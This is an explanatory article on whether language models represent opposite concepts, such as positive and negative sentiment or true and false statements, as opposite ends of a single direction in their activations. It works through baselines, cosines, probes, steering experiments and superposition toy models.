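# Opposite Concepts on a Single Axis in Language Model Activations

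## What it means for opposite concepts to share one direction

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list many times before predicting the next token. Researchers can often recover the tone or topic of a passage from these lists with simple arithmetic. Many of the properties they study come in pairs of opposites, such as positive and negative sentiment, true and false statements, or harmful and harmless requests. Each pair might correspond to one quantity with a sign, like degrees above and below zero, so that changing plus to minus turns one concept into the other. This hypothesis combines several claims, and some of them can be true when others are false.

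### Activations, directions and projections

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the layers share a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the *residual stream*. It starts as the token's initial vector, and each layer reads from it and adds its output to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A single entry need not mean anything, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give a model with identical behaviour. So researchers look for meaning in *directions*, unit vectors that can point anywhere in the space.

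Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a researcher averages a model's activations over three sets of film reviews and gets these (invented) figures:

| Reviews | Average activation | Minus the neutral average | Projection on (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (13, 4) | (3, 4) | 11 |
| Neutral | (10, 0) | (0, 0) | 6 |
| Negative | (7, −4) | (−3, −4) | 1 |

The most common way to compute a sentiment direction is the *difference of means*, the positive average minus the negative one. Here that is (6, 8), which has length 10, so the unit vector is (0.6, 0.8). The *projection* of an activation onto this direction is their dot product. For the positive reviews it is 0.6 × 13 + 0.8 × 4 = 11. Neutral reviews project to 6, so the sign indicates sentiment only when projections are measured from this *neutral baseline*. Positive reviews lie 5 units above it and negative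 reviews 5 units below.

*Cosine similarity* measures how similar two vectors are in direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For the two displacements from neutral, (3, 4) and (−3, −4), it is −25 / (5 × 5) = −1, so they are exactly opposite, or *antipodal*. If the researcher forgets to subtract the baseline and compares (13, 4) with (7, −4), the result is 75 / (√185 × √65), about +0.68, which makes the two opposite concepts appear similar.

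Most pairs of vectors in a real model are close to perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine near −1 is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance, while unrelated concepts would give a cosine near 0. Values in between also occur. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) compared a direction for "this argument is valid" with one for "this statement is true" in two Qwen models and found average cosines from 0.53 to 0.64. The cosines between the validity direction and two control concepts stayed between −0.17 and 0.13.

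A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations. A linear probe projects an activation onto a direction and compares the result with a threshold, which in the table could be 6. *Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. For example, subtracting 5 times the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the positive average gives the neutral average, and subtracting 10 times that direction gives the negative average.

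Different methods of finding a direction mostly agree, at least for sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods to find the sentiment direction in the small model GPT-2, including a difference of means, a trained probe, and the axis of greatest variation in the data. The cosines between the resulting directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, compared with at most 0.02 with a random vector. However, all five methods used the same positive and negative adjectives, and changing the examples being compared can matter far more than changing the method.

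### Three kinds of opposite

The word "opposite" covers relations with different logic, and they raise different expectations about geometry.

*Contradictories* are opposites with no middle between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) gives the pair "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting", of which exactly one must be true. True and false work the same way when applied to a plain factual statement. Aristotle, who introduced the classification, held that only statements can contradict each other, because only statements can be true or false. But language models also process text that asserts nothing, such as questions, commands and greetings. The activations for this text are a possible neutral baseline, so it makes sense to ask whether true and false statements lie on opposite sides of it, even though logic allows no value between true and false.

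*Contraries* are opposites with a middle. A person cannot be both happy and sad in the same respect at the same time, but can be neither. Good and bad are also contraries, and much text is neutral between them. A signed quantity seems most natural for this kind of opposite.

Another kind of opposition is *presence against absence*, which descends from what Aristotle called possession and privation. Ghomi's *Aristotle on Opposition* gives Aristotle's example of sight and blindness. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, fits this kind. A reply that is not sycophantic is usually just an ordinary reply, so the "opposite" class is the neutral baseline. Contrarianism, bluntness and honesty are all candidates for what lies on the far side of that baseline, though perhaps nothing in particular does.

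Researchers build this distinction into their measurements when they choose what to compare. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, illustrate it with a positive, a negative and a neutral sentence: "This film is wonderful", "This film is awful" and "This film lasts two hours". Subtracting the average activation for negative sentences from the average for positive ones is a bipolar comparison, μ₊ − μ₋. Subtracting the average for neutral sentences instead is a unipolar one, μ₊ − μ₀.

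They use these words only for the comparison a researcher makes. Calling the *concept* bipolar makes the stronger claim that its two poles lie in opposite directions from the neutral baseline. A unipolar concept is present or absent and has no opposite pole. Another paper, *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026), describes sentiment and political leaning as inherently bipolar. That is reasonable as a description of what the words mean, but a model's activations may not represent the two poles as opposite directions.

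### Three claims about one axis

"Positive and negative share one axis" can mean any of three things.

The *readout claim* is that a single projection separates the two classes. It is the weakest of the three claims and the easiest to test, since a linear probe that classifies unseen examples well is enough. Even so, a pair that looks like an obvious opposition to a person may fail the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for white against black stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues also stress that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not whether later layers use it to produce the output.

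The *geometric claim* is that the directions from a neutral baseline to the two poles have a cosine near −1. Testing this requires neutral texts as well as positive and negative ones. Any two averages lie on some line, so an experiment with only positive and negative examples will always produce an axis with one class at each end, however the model represents the concepts.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that stretching or shearing a space changes angles but keeps points on a common line, so it is fair to question how literally to take the cosine. Two concepts in exactly opposite directions from a baseline therefore stay opposite under any such change of coordinates, whereas a cosine of −0.6 can become almost any value. This makes near-perfect opposition a more robust finding than a moderately negative cosine.

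The *causal claim* is that subtracting a concept's vector produces the opposite behaviour, and not merely less of the original. Weak experiments can easily appear to confirm this. Bertolazzi and colleagues asked models to judge arguments as valid or invalid, then added the validity vector when the answer was "invalid" and subtracted it when the answer was "valid". Nearly every answer flipped when they did this in late layers of one Qwen model, but almost none flipped in early layers. This is good evidence that the direction affects the judgement. But the models had only two possible answers, so a model that had only become less inclined to call an argument valid could also have answered "invalid". A test needs to allow a third, neutral outcome to distinguish reversing a concept from removing it.

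It is also unsafe to infer the causal claim from the readout claim, because the best direction for detecting a concept need not be the best one for steering it. Yao and colleagues show that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. When the scale of a coordinate doubles, the matching entry of a steering vector also doubles, but the matching entry of a probe must halve to give the same reading.

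In a second invented example, the readout claim holds but the other two fail. Plain replies average (10, 0), flattering replies (14, 0) and scathing replies (10, 3). Suppose later layers compute flattery from how far the first number exceeds 10, and scorn from the second number. The flattery vector, flattering minus plain, is (4, 0).

- Readout: on the direction (1, 0), flattering replies project to 14 and scathing ones to 10. A threshold of 12 separates them perfectly.
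- Geometry: the displacements from plain are (4, 0) and (0, 3). Their dot product is 0, so their cosine is 0 and not −1.
- Causation: subtracting the flattery vector once from a flattering reply gives (10, 0), a plain reply. Subtracting it again gives (6, 0). The second number has not moved, so the flattery is gone and no scorn has arrived.

The probe in this example detects only flattery, so it cannot distinguish a scathing reply from a plain one. If a researcher had instead computed flattering minus scathing, the vector would be (4, −3). Subtracting that vector from a plain reply gives (6, 3), which includes scorn only because the vector already had a scorn component.

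In real models, adding a vector shifts the projection by a fixed amount but may not change the text as intended. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues added difference-of-means vectors for sentiment, political leaning and depression in five models, and had another model judge the resulting text. The judge rated the steered text as expressing the intended pole more strongly than the unsteered text in only 13.4% of comparisons, with ties counted as failures. Asking for the intended pole in the prompt reached 74.4%. These figures depend on the strengths and layers they chose, so they do not refute the causal claim, but they are a reason to check the text itself.

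### From word arithmetic to the linear representation hypothesis

The idea that a direction can represent a meaning goes back to word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that in the vectors learned by an early neural language model, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Adding a male-to-female vector to "king" gives a vector near "queen", and subtracting it from "queen" gives one near "king". The pattern was less consistent than this example suggests. Lee and colleagues cite one widely used set of word vectors that solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

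The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. It is false as a claim about all concepts, since some models represent the days of the week in a circle. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave a precise version for binary concepts. They start from pairs of words that differ in only one respect, such as king and queen or man and woman, and give each concept an order, such as male⇒female. The order determines the vector's sign, so female⇒male is the same vector negated.

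Their central result takes a few lines. At its last step a model has a vector λ for the context so far and a vector γ for every word in its vocabulary, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ). Dividing the probabilities of two words cancels the constant of proportionality:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

Suppose that for every male–female pair the difference on the right is a positive multiple of one shared vector g. Then λ · g determines the odds for every pair. When it is positive, "queen" is more likely than "king" and "woman" is more likely than "man". When it is negative, the male words are more likely, and at zero the odds are even. Park and colleagues also prove that, under suitable assumptions, a matching vector exists on the context side. Adding it to λ raises the odds of the female word without changing the odds for unrelated choices, such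 as French or English.

They tested this on LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, with 27 concepts. For each pair of words, they checked whether the difference between the two words' vectors lined up with the direction estimated from the concept's other pairs. These differences lined up better than those of random word pairs for 26 concepts, including small⇒big, but not for thing⇒part. In a steering test, they gave the model the context "Long live the", which it would most likely have continued with "king". As they added more of the male⇒female vector, "queen" became the most likely next word, "lady" and "woman" entered the top five, and "king" dropped out of the top five.

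This supports the readout claim and a limited form of the causal one. The formula compares two words given that the next word is one of them, so any probability "queen" loses, "king" must gain. The opposition comes from defining the concept by a pair of words. The formula has no neutral term, so the geometric claim does not apply to it. As Lee and colleagues point out, the theory also covers only the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure and the most effective steering in the middle layers. Nobody has a good explanation for this mismatch yet.

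Not all concepts come in pairs. In a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) study concepts without a natural contrast, such as whether a text is about an animal. They give each concept its own vector instead of a direction between two poles. Texts that are not about animals cover tax law, weather and most other subjects, so there is no reason to expect them all to lie at the opposite end of an axis from texts about animals.

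## How the choice of comparison can create or hide opposition

Research on value-laden concepts usually starts by taking the difference between the mean activations of two sets of examples, one for each pole. If positive minus negative gives a vector v, then negative minus positive gives −v, so the "positivity" and "negativity" directions have a cosine of exactly −1 however the model handles the concept. A researcher who split a set of reviews by whether they came from odd or even days of the month would also get two opposite directions. A cosine of −1 between a difference vector and its reverse is therefore no evidence that the model uses a bipolar axis.

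A sentiment vector usually succeeds on new reviews, where the odd-and-even vector would fail, and this supports the readout claim. Testing the geometric claim requires a different comparison, and the result can depend heavily on which comparison the researcher picks.

### An axis without labels

Some methods find an axis without knowing which example belongs to which pole. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) used pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each pair i, dᵢ is the activation for the true sentence minus the activation for the false one. The axis is the unit vector v that maximizes the sum of (dᵢ · v)² over all pairs. Swapping the labels of a pair turns dᵢ into −dᵢ, which leaves the square unchanged. Scrambling the labels within each pair would therefore give the same axis and lose only the information about which end is "true",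 a single sign for the whole dataset.

Other steps still depend on labels. Writing the pairs required knowing the facts, and fixing the sign and scoring the result both require knowing which sentences are true. On held-out pairs from a set of 45 well-known facts, the axis in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B ranked a random true statement above a random false one with probability 0.938. Vicidomini then reran the whole procedure 200 times, swapping labels at random within pairs. The average was 0.588, which is above one half partly because each run's score comes from its best layer, and no run reached 0.938. This is good evidence for the readout claim, but it cannot test the geometric claim because the pairs contain no neutral statements.

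Ignoring signs can produce a leading direction along which some pairs point one way and the rest point the other way. This happened when Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated statements. The leading direction had a cosine of 0.96 with the direction that puts true affirmative and true negated statements on opposite sides, and only 0.16 with the direction that puts them on the same side.

The result also depends on where the researcher reads the activation. Vicidomini ended every sentence with a full stop and read the activation there, so that both sentences in a pair ended in the same token. Without the full stop, the last token is the answer ("star" or "planet"), and the difference between the two activations also reflects which word each sentence ends in. Removing the full stop shrank the average advantage of a full linear probe over the single axis from 0.094 to 0.016, which would have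 made truth look almost perfectly one-dimensional.

### What the two poles share

Let a and b be the vectors for two poles, measured from any origin. Define

s = (a + b)/2 and d = (a − b)/2,

so that a = s + d and b = s − d. The vector s is what the poles share and d is what distinguishes them. If a and b have equal length, s and d are perpendicular, since s · d = (|a|² − |b|²)/4 = 0. Then a · b = |s|² − |d|², while |a| |b| = |s|² + |d|², which gives

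cos(a, b) = (|s|² − |d|²) / (|s|² + |d|²).

If two opposite concepts have vectors s + d and s − d, with s and d orthogonal, |s| = 3 and |d| = 1, their cosine is 8/10 = 0.8, and they look alike. Subtracting their mean, s, leaves d and −d, whose cosine is −1. The cosine would also be −1 if |d| were 0.001, so centring two vectors on their own midpoint can't test whether the concepts are opposites.

The cosine depends only on how long the shared part is relative to the difference. It is 0 when the two are equally long and falls below −0.9 only when the shared part is less than about 0.23 times as long as the difference, so a fairly small shared part is enough to prevent near-perfect opposition.

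Raw activations have a large shared component because all activations in a model tend to have a common offset. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.362 between cluster averages in one layer of Pythia-160m, a small open model, and 0.002 after centring. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) proposed subtracting the mean when making steering vectors. A difference of two means does not need centring because any constant offset cancels, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out.

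Measuring both poles from a neutral baseline also removes the offset, and s is then the displacement from the neutral average to the midpoint of the two poles. Glowing and scathing reviews both express an opinion, and probably both use stronger words than a neutral review, so they may differ from neutral partly in the same direction. In that case neutral sentences lie off the sentiment axis, and the cosine is above −1 even though d still distinguishes positive from negative reviews. A cosine of 0 could result from two unrelated concepts, or from a signed axis plus an equally long shared component for "has an opinion".

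An experiment in *The Geometry Of Conceptors* suggests that the shared part can be large. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues moved activations the same distance along two directions and measured the change in a linear score for which pole a text expresses. Averaged over five models and three concepts (sentiment, politics and depression), the score rose by 0.294 standardised units along positive minus negative, but by only 0.055 along positive minus neutral. Most of the positive minus neutral vector therefore apparently had little to do with the choice between poles. The comparison somewhat favours positive minus negative, though, because the researchers trained the score to tell those two poles apart.

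### What the baseline adds

A neutral baseline can hide opposition if it differs from both poles in some irrelevant way. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) gives an extreme example with 136 mathematical concepts. When all the concept vectors used a single baseline, the average cosine between them was 0.68 to 0.84 across four models. One such baseline was text about history, cooking, law and other non-mathematical subjects. Subtracting it leaves "this is mathematics" in every vector, and this shared part can obscure any opposition between two concepts. In the formula above, a cosine of 0.8 means the shared part is three times as long as the difference.

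Matching the topic helps, but even then "neutral" can mean several things. For the sentence "I found the film wonderfully engaging", Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote three comparisons:

- negative: "I found the film painfully dull"
- descriptive: "I watched the film in the evening"
- indifferent: "I had no strong feelings about the film"

They computed each difference of means on some topics, then measured what share of the squared length of the same difference on unseen topics lay along it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 24% against negative sentences, 53% against descriptive ones and 88% against indifferent ones. Indifference also gave the highest share in three of the other four models. A high share does not necessarily make indifference the best baseline. Sentences of indifference probably resemble one another whatever the topic, so the vector may consist largely of a component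 for "does not profess indifference". Both poles would have that component, which would raise the cosine between them.

The choice of comparison can even reverse a steering vector's effect. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) tried to store a user's preferences as steering vectors in two Qwen3.5 models. To store "I can't stand jazz music", Jumle took the activations for that statement and subtracted either those for "I'm a huge jazz fan", the average for eight statements such as "I can't stand rock music", or those for the same conversation with no stated preference. The larger model then scored both models' later recommendations, giving +1 if they fitted the user's taste and −1 if they went against it.

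| Subtracted from the dislike | Change in score, 2B model | Change in score, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite statement | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Other dislikes | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| No stated preference | −0.25 | −0.31 |

With two of the three comparisons, the assistant recommended what the user disliked. Jumle explains this with the same kind of decomposition. The user's statement adds a topic (jazz) and an attitude (dislike) to the activations. Subtracting the opposite statement cancels the topic and leaves the attitude, while subtracting other dislikes cancels the attitude and leaves jazz. When neither cancels, the topic outweighs the attitude. The test included only eight dislikes, but the reversal with other dislikes occurred for all eight in both models.

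### Centring many concepts at once

Researchers who compare many concepts often subtract the average of all the concept vectors before computing cosines. This forces some negative cosines into the results. Take n vectors that sum to zero, as they must after centring, and suppose each has length r. The squared length of their sum is zero, and expanding it gives n squared lengths plus n(n − 1) dot products:

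0 = n r² + n(n − 1) r² c,

where c is the average cosine over all pairs. Therefore c = −1/(n − 1). For two concepts this is −1, for three it is −0.5 and for twenty it is about −0.05. If the lengths differ, the exact result holds for the average dot product and only roughly for the average cosine.

Abrahao (2026) gives this proof in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* and uses it to retract claims from an earlier version, which had treated an average cosine near −1/(n − 1) as a sign of learned structure. The cosines of individual pairs can still vary, so their pattern can be informative. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) centred vectors for 20 human values and examined which pairs were closer together or further apart than others, which the fixed average does not determine.

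The sign of a single centred cosine is harder to interpret, since it depends on which other concepts are in the set. For example, a = (3, 1) and b = (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8. Centring them as a pair subtracts their mean, (3, 0), which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. Adding a third concept at (3, 6) moves the mean to (3, 2). The centred vectors for a and b are then (0, −1) and (0, −3), and their cosine is +1, even though the original a and b are unchanged.

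### A fair test

These problems suggest a procedure for testing whether a concept is bipolar:

1. Write neutral texts that match both poles in topic, length and phrasing, preferably in more than one style.
2. Compute a separate vector for each pole, subtracting the neutral average from the pole's average.
3. Take the cosine of the two vectors, and compare it with the cosines that the same steps give for randomly relabelled texts and for pairs of unrelated concepts.
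4. Steer neutral prompts with each vector, once adding it and once subtracting it, and allow "neutral" as a verdict on the output.

The random comparison in step 3 matters because the two vectors share a baseline and therefore share its sampling error. Suppose the model has no representation of the concept and the three sets of text are equally large. Each average then differs from the true mean by a random error, and these errors (e₊, e₋ and e₀) have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular. The two pole vectors are e₊ − e₀ and e₋ − e₀. Their dot product is about |e₀|² and each has a squared length of about 2|e₀|², so their cosine is about +0.5. Using a different half of the neutral texts for each pole brings the expected cosine to about 0. Centring the two poles on their midpoint instead would give a cosine of −1 for the same data.

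The unrelated pairs show how much similarity comes from the baseline. If unrelated concepts have an average cosine of 0.7, as the mathematical ones do, then 0.2 between two supposed opposites is unusually low. This suggests that a large shared component is hiding a signed difference, which a better-matched baseline might reveal.

Step 4 uses the separate pole vectors because the usual positive-minus-negative vector is computed using negative examples. If subtracting the positive-minus-neutral vector on a neutral prompt produces negative text, the opposition must come from the model. If it produces only flat or garbled text, the causal claim fails for that vector. The two poles can also behave differently. In *Negative Before Positive* (2026), adding more of a good-news direction steadily made the output more positive in every model, while the effect of a separately extracted negative-control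 direction varied by model and was strongly inverted in Llama-1B.

Steering experiments need their own controls because any large change to the activations can alter the output. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares difference-of-means vectors with random vectors of the same length, vectors from shuffled labels, and vectors that disrupt unrelated prompts equally. The real vectors had an average effect of 0.124 in the intended direction, while all three controls had almost none. But a single random vector would be a weak control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. Relative to that control, steering still raised the behaviour by 23.7 points and lowered it by 17.8 at the weaker of the two strengths.

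### One vector or a subspace

A difference vector might also be too simple a summary of a concept. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared difference vectors with a *conceptor*, a filter fitted to the activations of both poles together. The fit finds the directions along which these pooled activations are largest. The filter then multiplies an activation's component along each direction by σ/(σ + α⁻²), where σ is the average squared size of the pooled activations along that direction and α is a setting. Components along strong directions pass almost unchanged, while those along weak ones shrink towards zero. A conceptor is therefore a soft version of a *subspace*, a set of directions kept together. To steer, the researchers replaced the activation with its filtered version or blended the two.

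They tested sentiment steering in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, on positive and negative prompts:

| Method | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive minus negative vector | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Negative minus positive vector | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Conceptor | 0.76 | 0.48 |

These are *win ratios*. A ratio of 0.64 means that for 64% of the positive prompts, a sentiment classifier scored the steered output as more positive than the unsteered one. On negative prompts, a win means the steered output scored as more negative. The ratio measures how often the score moved in the right direction, not how far it moved.

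Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that the conceptor is balanced and the vectors are biased towards one pole, which is true if the aim is to make happy text happier and sad text sadder. On a signed axis, this bias is expected, because adding a positive vector should make negative text less negative. The vectors' win ratio of 0.16 on negative prompts therefore supports the two-ended picture. The conceptor's ratio of 0.48 is close to what a change with no systematic effect on sentiment would score, which is about 0.5 if there were no ties. The paper's smaller test set has 25 prompts per pole, so each ratio has a sampling error of around 0.1.

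In the paper's main comparison, the "DiffMean" baseline is the average of *both* poles minus the average of random sentences. In the notation above, this is s, with the difference d cancelled out. On 500 new prompts, the conceptor scored 0.68 to the baseline's 0.56, but this is little evidence of how well d would have done.

Adding a fixed vector shifts every text's activation in the same direction, while a filter rescales the activation. The two have different effects even on one axis. If positive texts sit at +5 and negative ones at −5, adding 2 gives +7 and −3, but multiplying by 1.4 gives +7 and −7. In their later paper, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested a one-axis method that pushed each activation along the positive-minus-negative line, away from the midpoint. This strengthened the linear score for both poles in all 30 combinations of model, concept and calibration, as did a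 conceptor with 20 directions. The conceptor was more reliable on individual held-out groups, succeeding on 112 of 120, compared with 76 for the one-axis method.

The result did not carry over to generated text, where pushing along the line beat the unsteered output in only 11.8% of comparisons, slightly worse than adding a fixed vector. A filter with a single direction beat it in 50.1%, compared with 47.1% for the full conceptor. The single-direction filter used the direction along which the pooled examples varied most, which may differ from the line between the two averages, and it also dampened everything else in the activation. It is unclear which of these differences produced the gain over the push.

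## Why training might put opposites at opposite ends of one axis

If a language model represents "good" and "bad" as opposite ends of one axis, it learned to do so in training, and there are two main explanations of how. The first is that a network with too few dimensions can save space by storing two concepts on one line if they rarely occur together. The second is that when two concepts shift the model's next-word predictions in opposite directions, one signed number can represent both.

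### Two features on one line

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "mentions a dog". There are far more features than a layer has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular to one another. Storing them in overlapping directions is called *superposition*. It causes *interference*, which means that reading one feature also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

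In the smallest example, a network stores two features in one dimension. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) discusses doing this with the weights (1, −1), so that the network keeps only the first feature minus the second. To read the features back, the network multiplies the stored number by the same two weights and applies a *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

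| Input | Stored number | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0.4) | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.6) | (0.6, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the first row, the active feature causes interference of −1 on the other, and the ReLU removes it. Opposite directions therefore cause no error when only one feature is active. With weights of (1, 1), the same input would give (1, 1), which the ReLU could not correct.

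The scheme fails when both features are active. The decoder reconstructs the input (1, 0.4) as a weaker version of the first feature, with no trace of the second. The input (1, 1) is stored as the same number as (0, 0), so no decoder can tell them apart. If the features were mercy and cruelty, a story full of both would be indistinguishable from a text with neither.

Whether the saving is worth this risk depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each is present, with value 1, with probability p, and both are present with probability q. Here are three ways to use the single dimension:

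| Weights | Squared error, one active | Squared error, both active | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first (1, 0) | 0 or 1 | 1 | p |
| Opposite (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2q |
| Merged (0.71, 0.71) | 0.5 | 0 | p − q |

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the first two rows for independent features, where q = p². If p is 0.1, q is 0.01 and the three errors are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.09, so the opposite arrangement has by far the smallest error. But if half of the texts with one feature also contain the other, q is 0.05 and the errors become 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05, so merging has the smallest error. Of these three options, opposite weights are best when q is less than p/3, meaning that fewer than a third of the texts with one feature also contain the other. The exact threshold depends on details of the network, such as whether it can also add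 a constant before the ReLU.

### The toy models of 2022

Elhage and colleagues trained many small networks of this type on artificial data, in which each feature was usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two antipodal pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. In larger networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, antipodal pairs were the main arrangement over a wide range of sparsity.

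The features in these runs were independent, so the paired features were not opposites in meaning. In a language model, the same pressure could pair cruelty with an unrelated concept, such as spark plugs, as easily as with mercy. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of sharing incidental and contrasts it with structural sharing, where concepts occupy the same dimensions because they are related. Its illustration of structural sharing, which puts heads and tails at opposite ends of a line, is a conceptual diagram rather than a measurement from a model.

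Elhage and colleagues then added correlations between features. They trained networks to represent two pairs of features in two dimensions. When only one feature of each pair could be active at a time, the networks represented these anti-correlated features in opposite directions. When the features of a pair were always active together, the networks made their directions perpendicular. Two dimensions were too few to do this for three such pairs, and the features of each pair ended up side by side.

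When correlated features were active more often, they merged. The network kept the combination (a + b)/√2 and lost (a − b)/√2. For a pair of opposites, the lost part contains the information about which of the two is present.

These results are at best suggestive for language models. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the neat geometry was partly specific to their set-up. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so a large model has much less need to represent two features as exact opposites.

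### Correlations in real text

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) later replaced the artificial data with real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia text, and trained small networks to compress and reconstruct these records. Words in real text are correlated in large groups, so interference between them can help. If "December" partly activates "Christmas", that improves the reconstruction when "Christmas" is also in the chunk, though it adds error otherwise. For 81% of the test chunks containing "Beatles", the other words in the chunk improved the reconstruction of "Beatles".

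As a result, related words ended up with overlapping directions and formed clusters by topic. The clusters were clearest when the network had few dimensions, or when training penalised large weights, as language model training usually does. This effect works against the one in the antipodal toy model, because two words from the same topic tend to have directions with a positive cosine.

Prieto and colleagues also tested 12 artificial features correlated in a ring, like the months of the year, where each feature occurs most often with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in antipodal pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. The antipodal pairs thus depended on a moderate shortage of dimensions.

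In a related experiment, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to sort inputs into seven classes using two dimensions. With uncorrelated inputs, the arrangement of the classes varied with the random starting point. When inputs from two classes always became active together, the two classes ended up perpendicular, while the arrangement of the others still varied. When correlations linked the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement every time. So the statistics of the data can largely determine the geometry.

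The perpendicular pairs here match what Elhage and colleagues found, but the clusters in the Wikipedia experiment do not. This is probably because a few topics account for much of the variation in thousands of words, so overlapping directions lose little information. In the 2022 toy models, every component of the data mattered, and merging two features lost a lot of information. Language is presumably closer to the Wikipedia case. But these networks only reconstructed or classified their inputs, and neither of the 2026 papers reports where antonyms ended up.

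### Why antonyms look alike

Opposites usually belong to the same topic. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", where "hot" and "cold" fill the same place in the sentence. Opposites also appear together in phrases such as "rich and poor".

The space-saving argument requires that opposite features are rarely active in the same activation. This is plausible for features that represent the current word, since "hot" and "cold" can't both occupy one position. It is less plausible for features that represent the themes of a passage, because a paragraph about bathwater may well contain both words, and the activation for a late token can carry information about everything before it.

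Measurements of word vectors are consistent with antonyms sharing a large component. In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) compared thousands of antonym and synonym pairs in the older word2vec and GloVe vectors, the input vectors of the language model BERT, and recent OpenAI embeddings. The cosine distributions for antonyms and synonyms looked much alike. If the whole vectors of antonyms pointed in opposite directions, their cosines would be near −1 and the two distributions would hardly overlap.

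Luisto also tried to distinguish antonym pairs from synonym pairs using the difference between the two words' vectors. On words absent from the training pairs, a linear classifier scored 0.47 to 0.52 depending on the embedding, no better than guessing, while a small neural network scored 0.64 to 0.85. The linear classifier could fail even if opposites lie on signed axes. If the order of the words in a pair is arbitrary, swapping them reverses the difference vector, and a linear classifier cannot confidently give both orders the same label. Even if hot and cold lie on a temperature axis and big and small on a size axis, there may also be no general direction for "antonym".

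Activations inside language models show the same similarity. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, examined the small models Pythia-70M and GPT-2 and the larger Llama 3.1 8B. Beyond the input layer, cosine similarity barely distinguished synonyms from antonyms in any of them, apart from a slight difference in Llama's last layer. Yet when both words appeared in a sentence such as "Consider happy and sad together", a linear probe recognised antonym pairs with a peak accuracy of 0.68 in Pythia, 0.73 in GPT-2 and 0.98 in Llama. Its accuracy was lower for synonyms, at 0.49, 0.54 and 0.74. So Llama's activations clearly encode that the words in a pair are opposites, but this doesn't imply that the two words lie at opposite ends of an axis.

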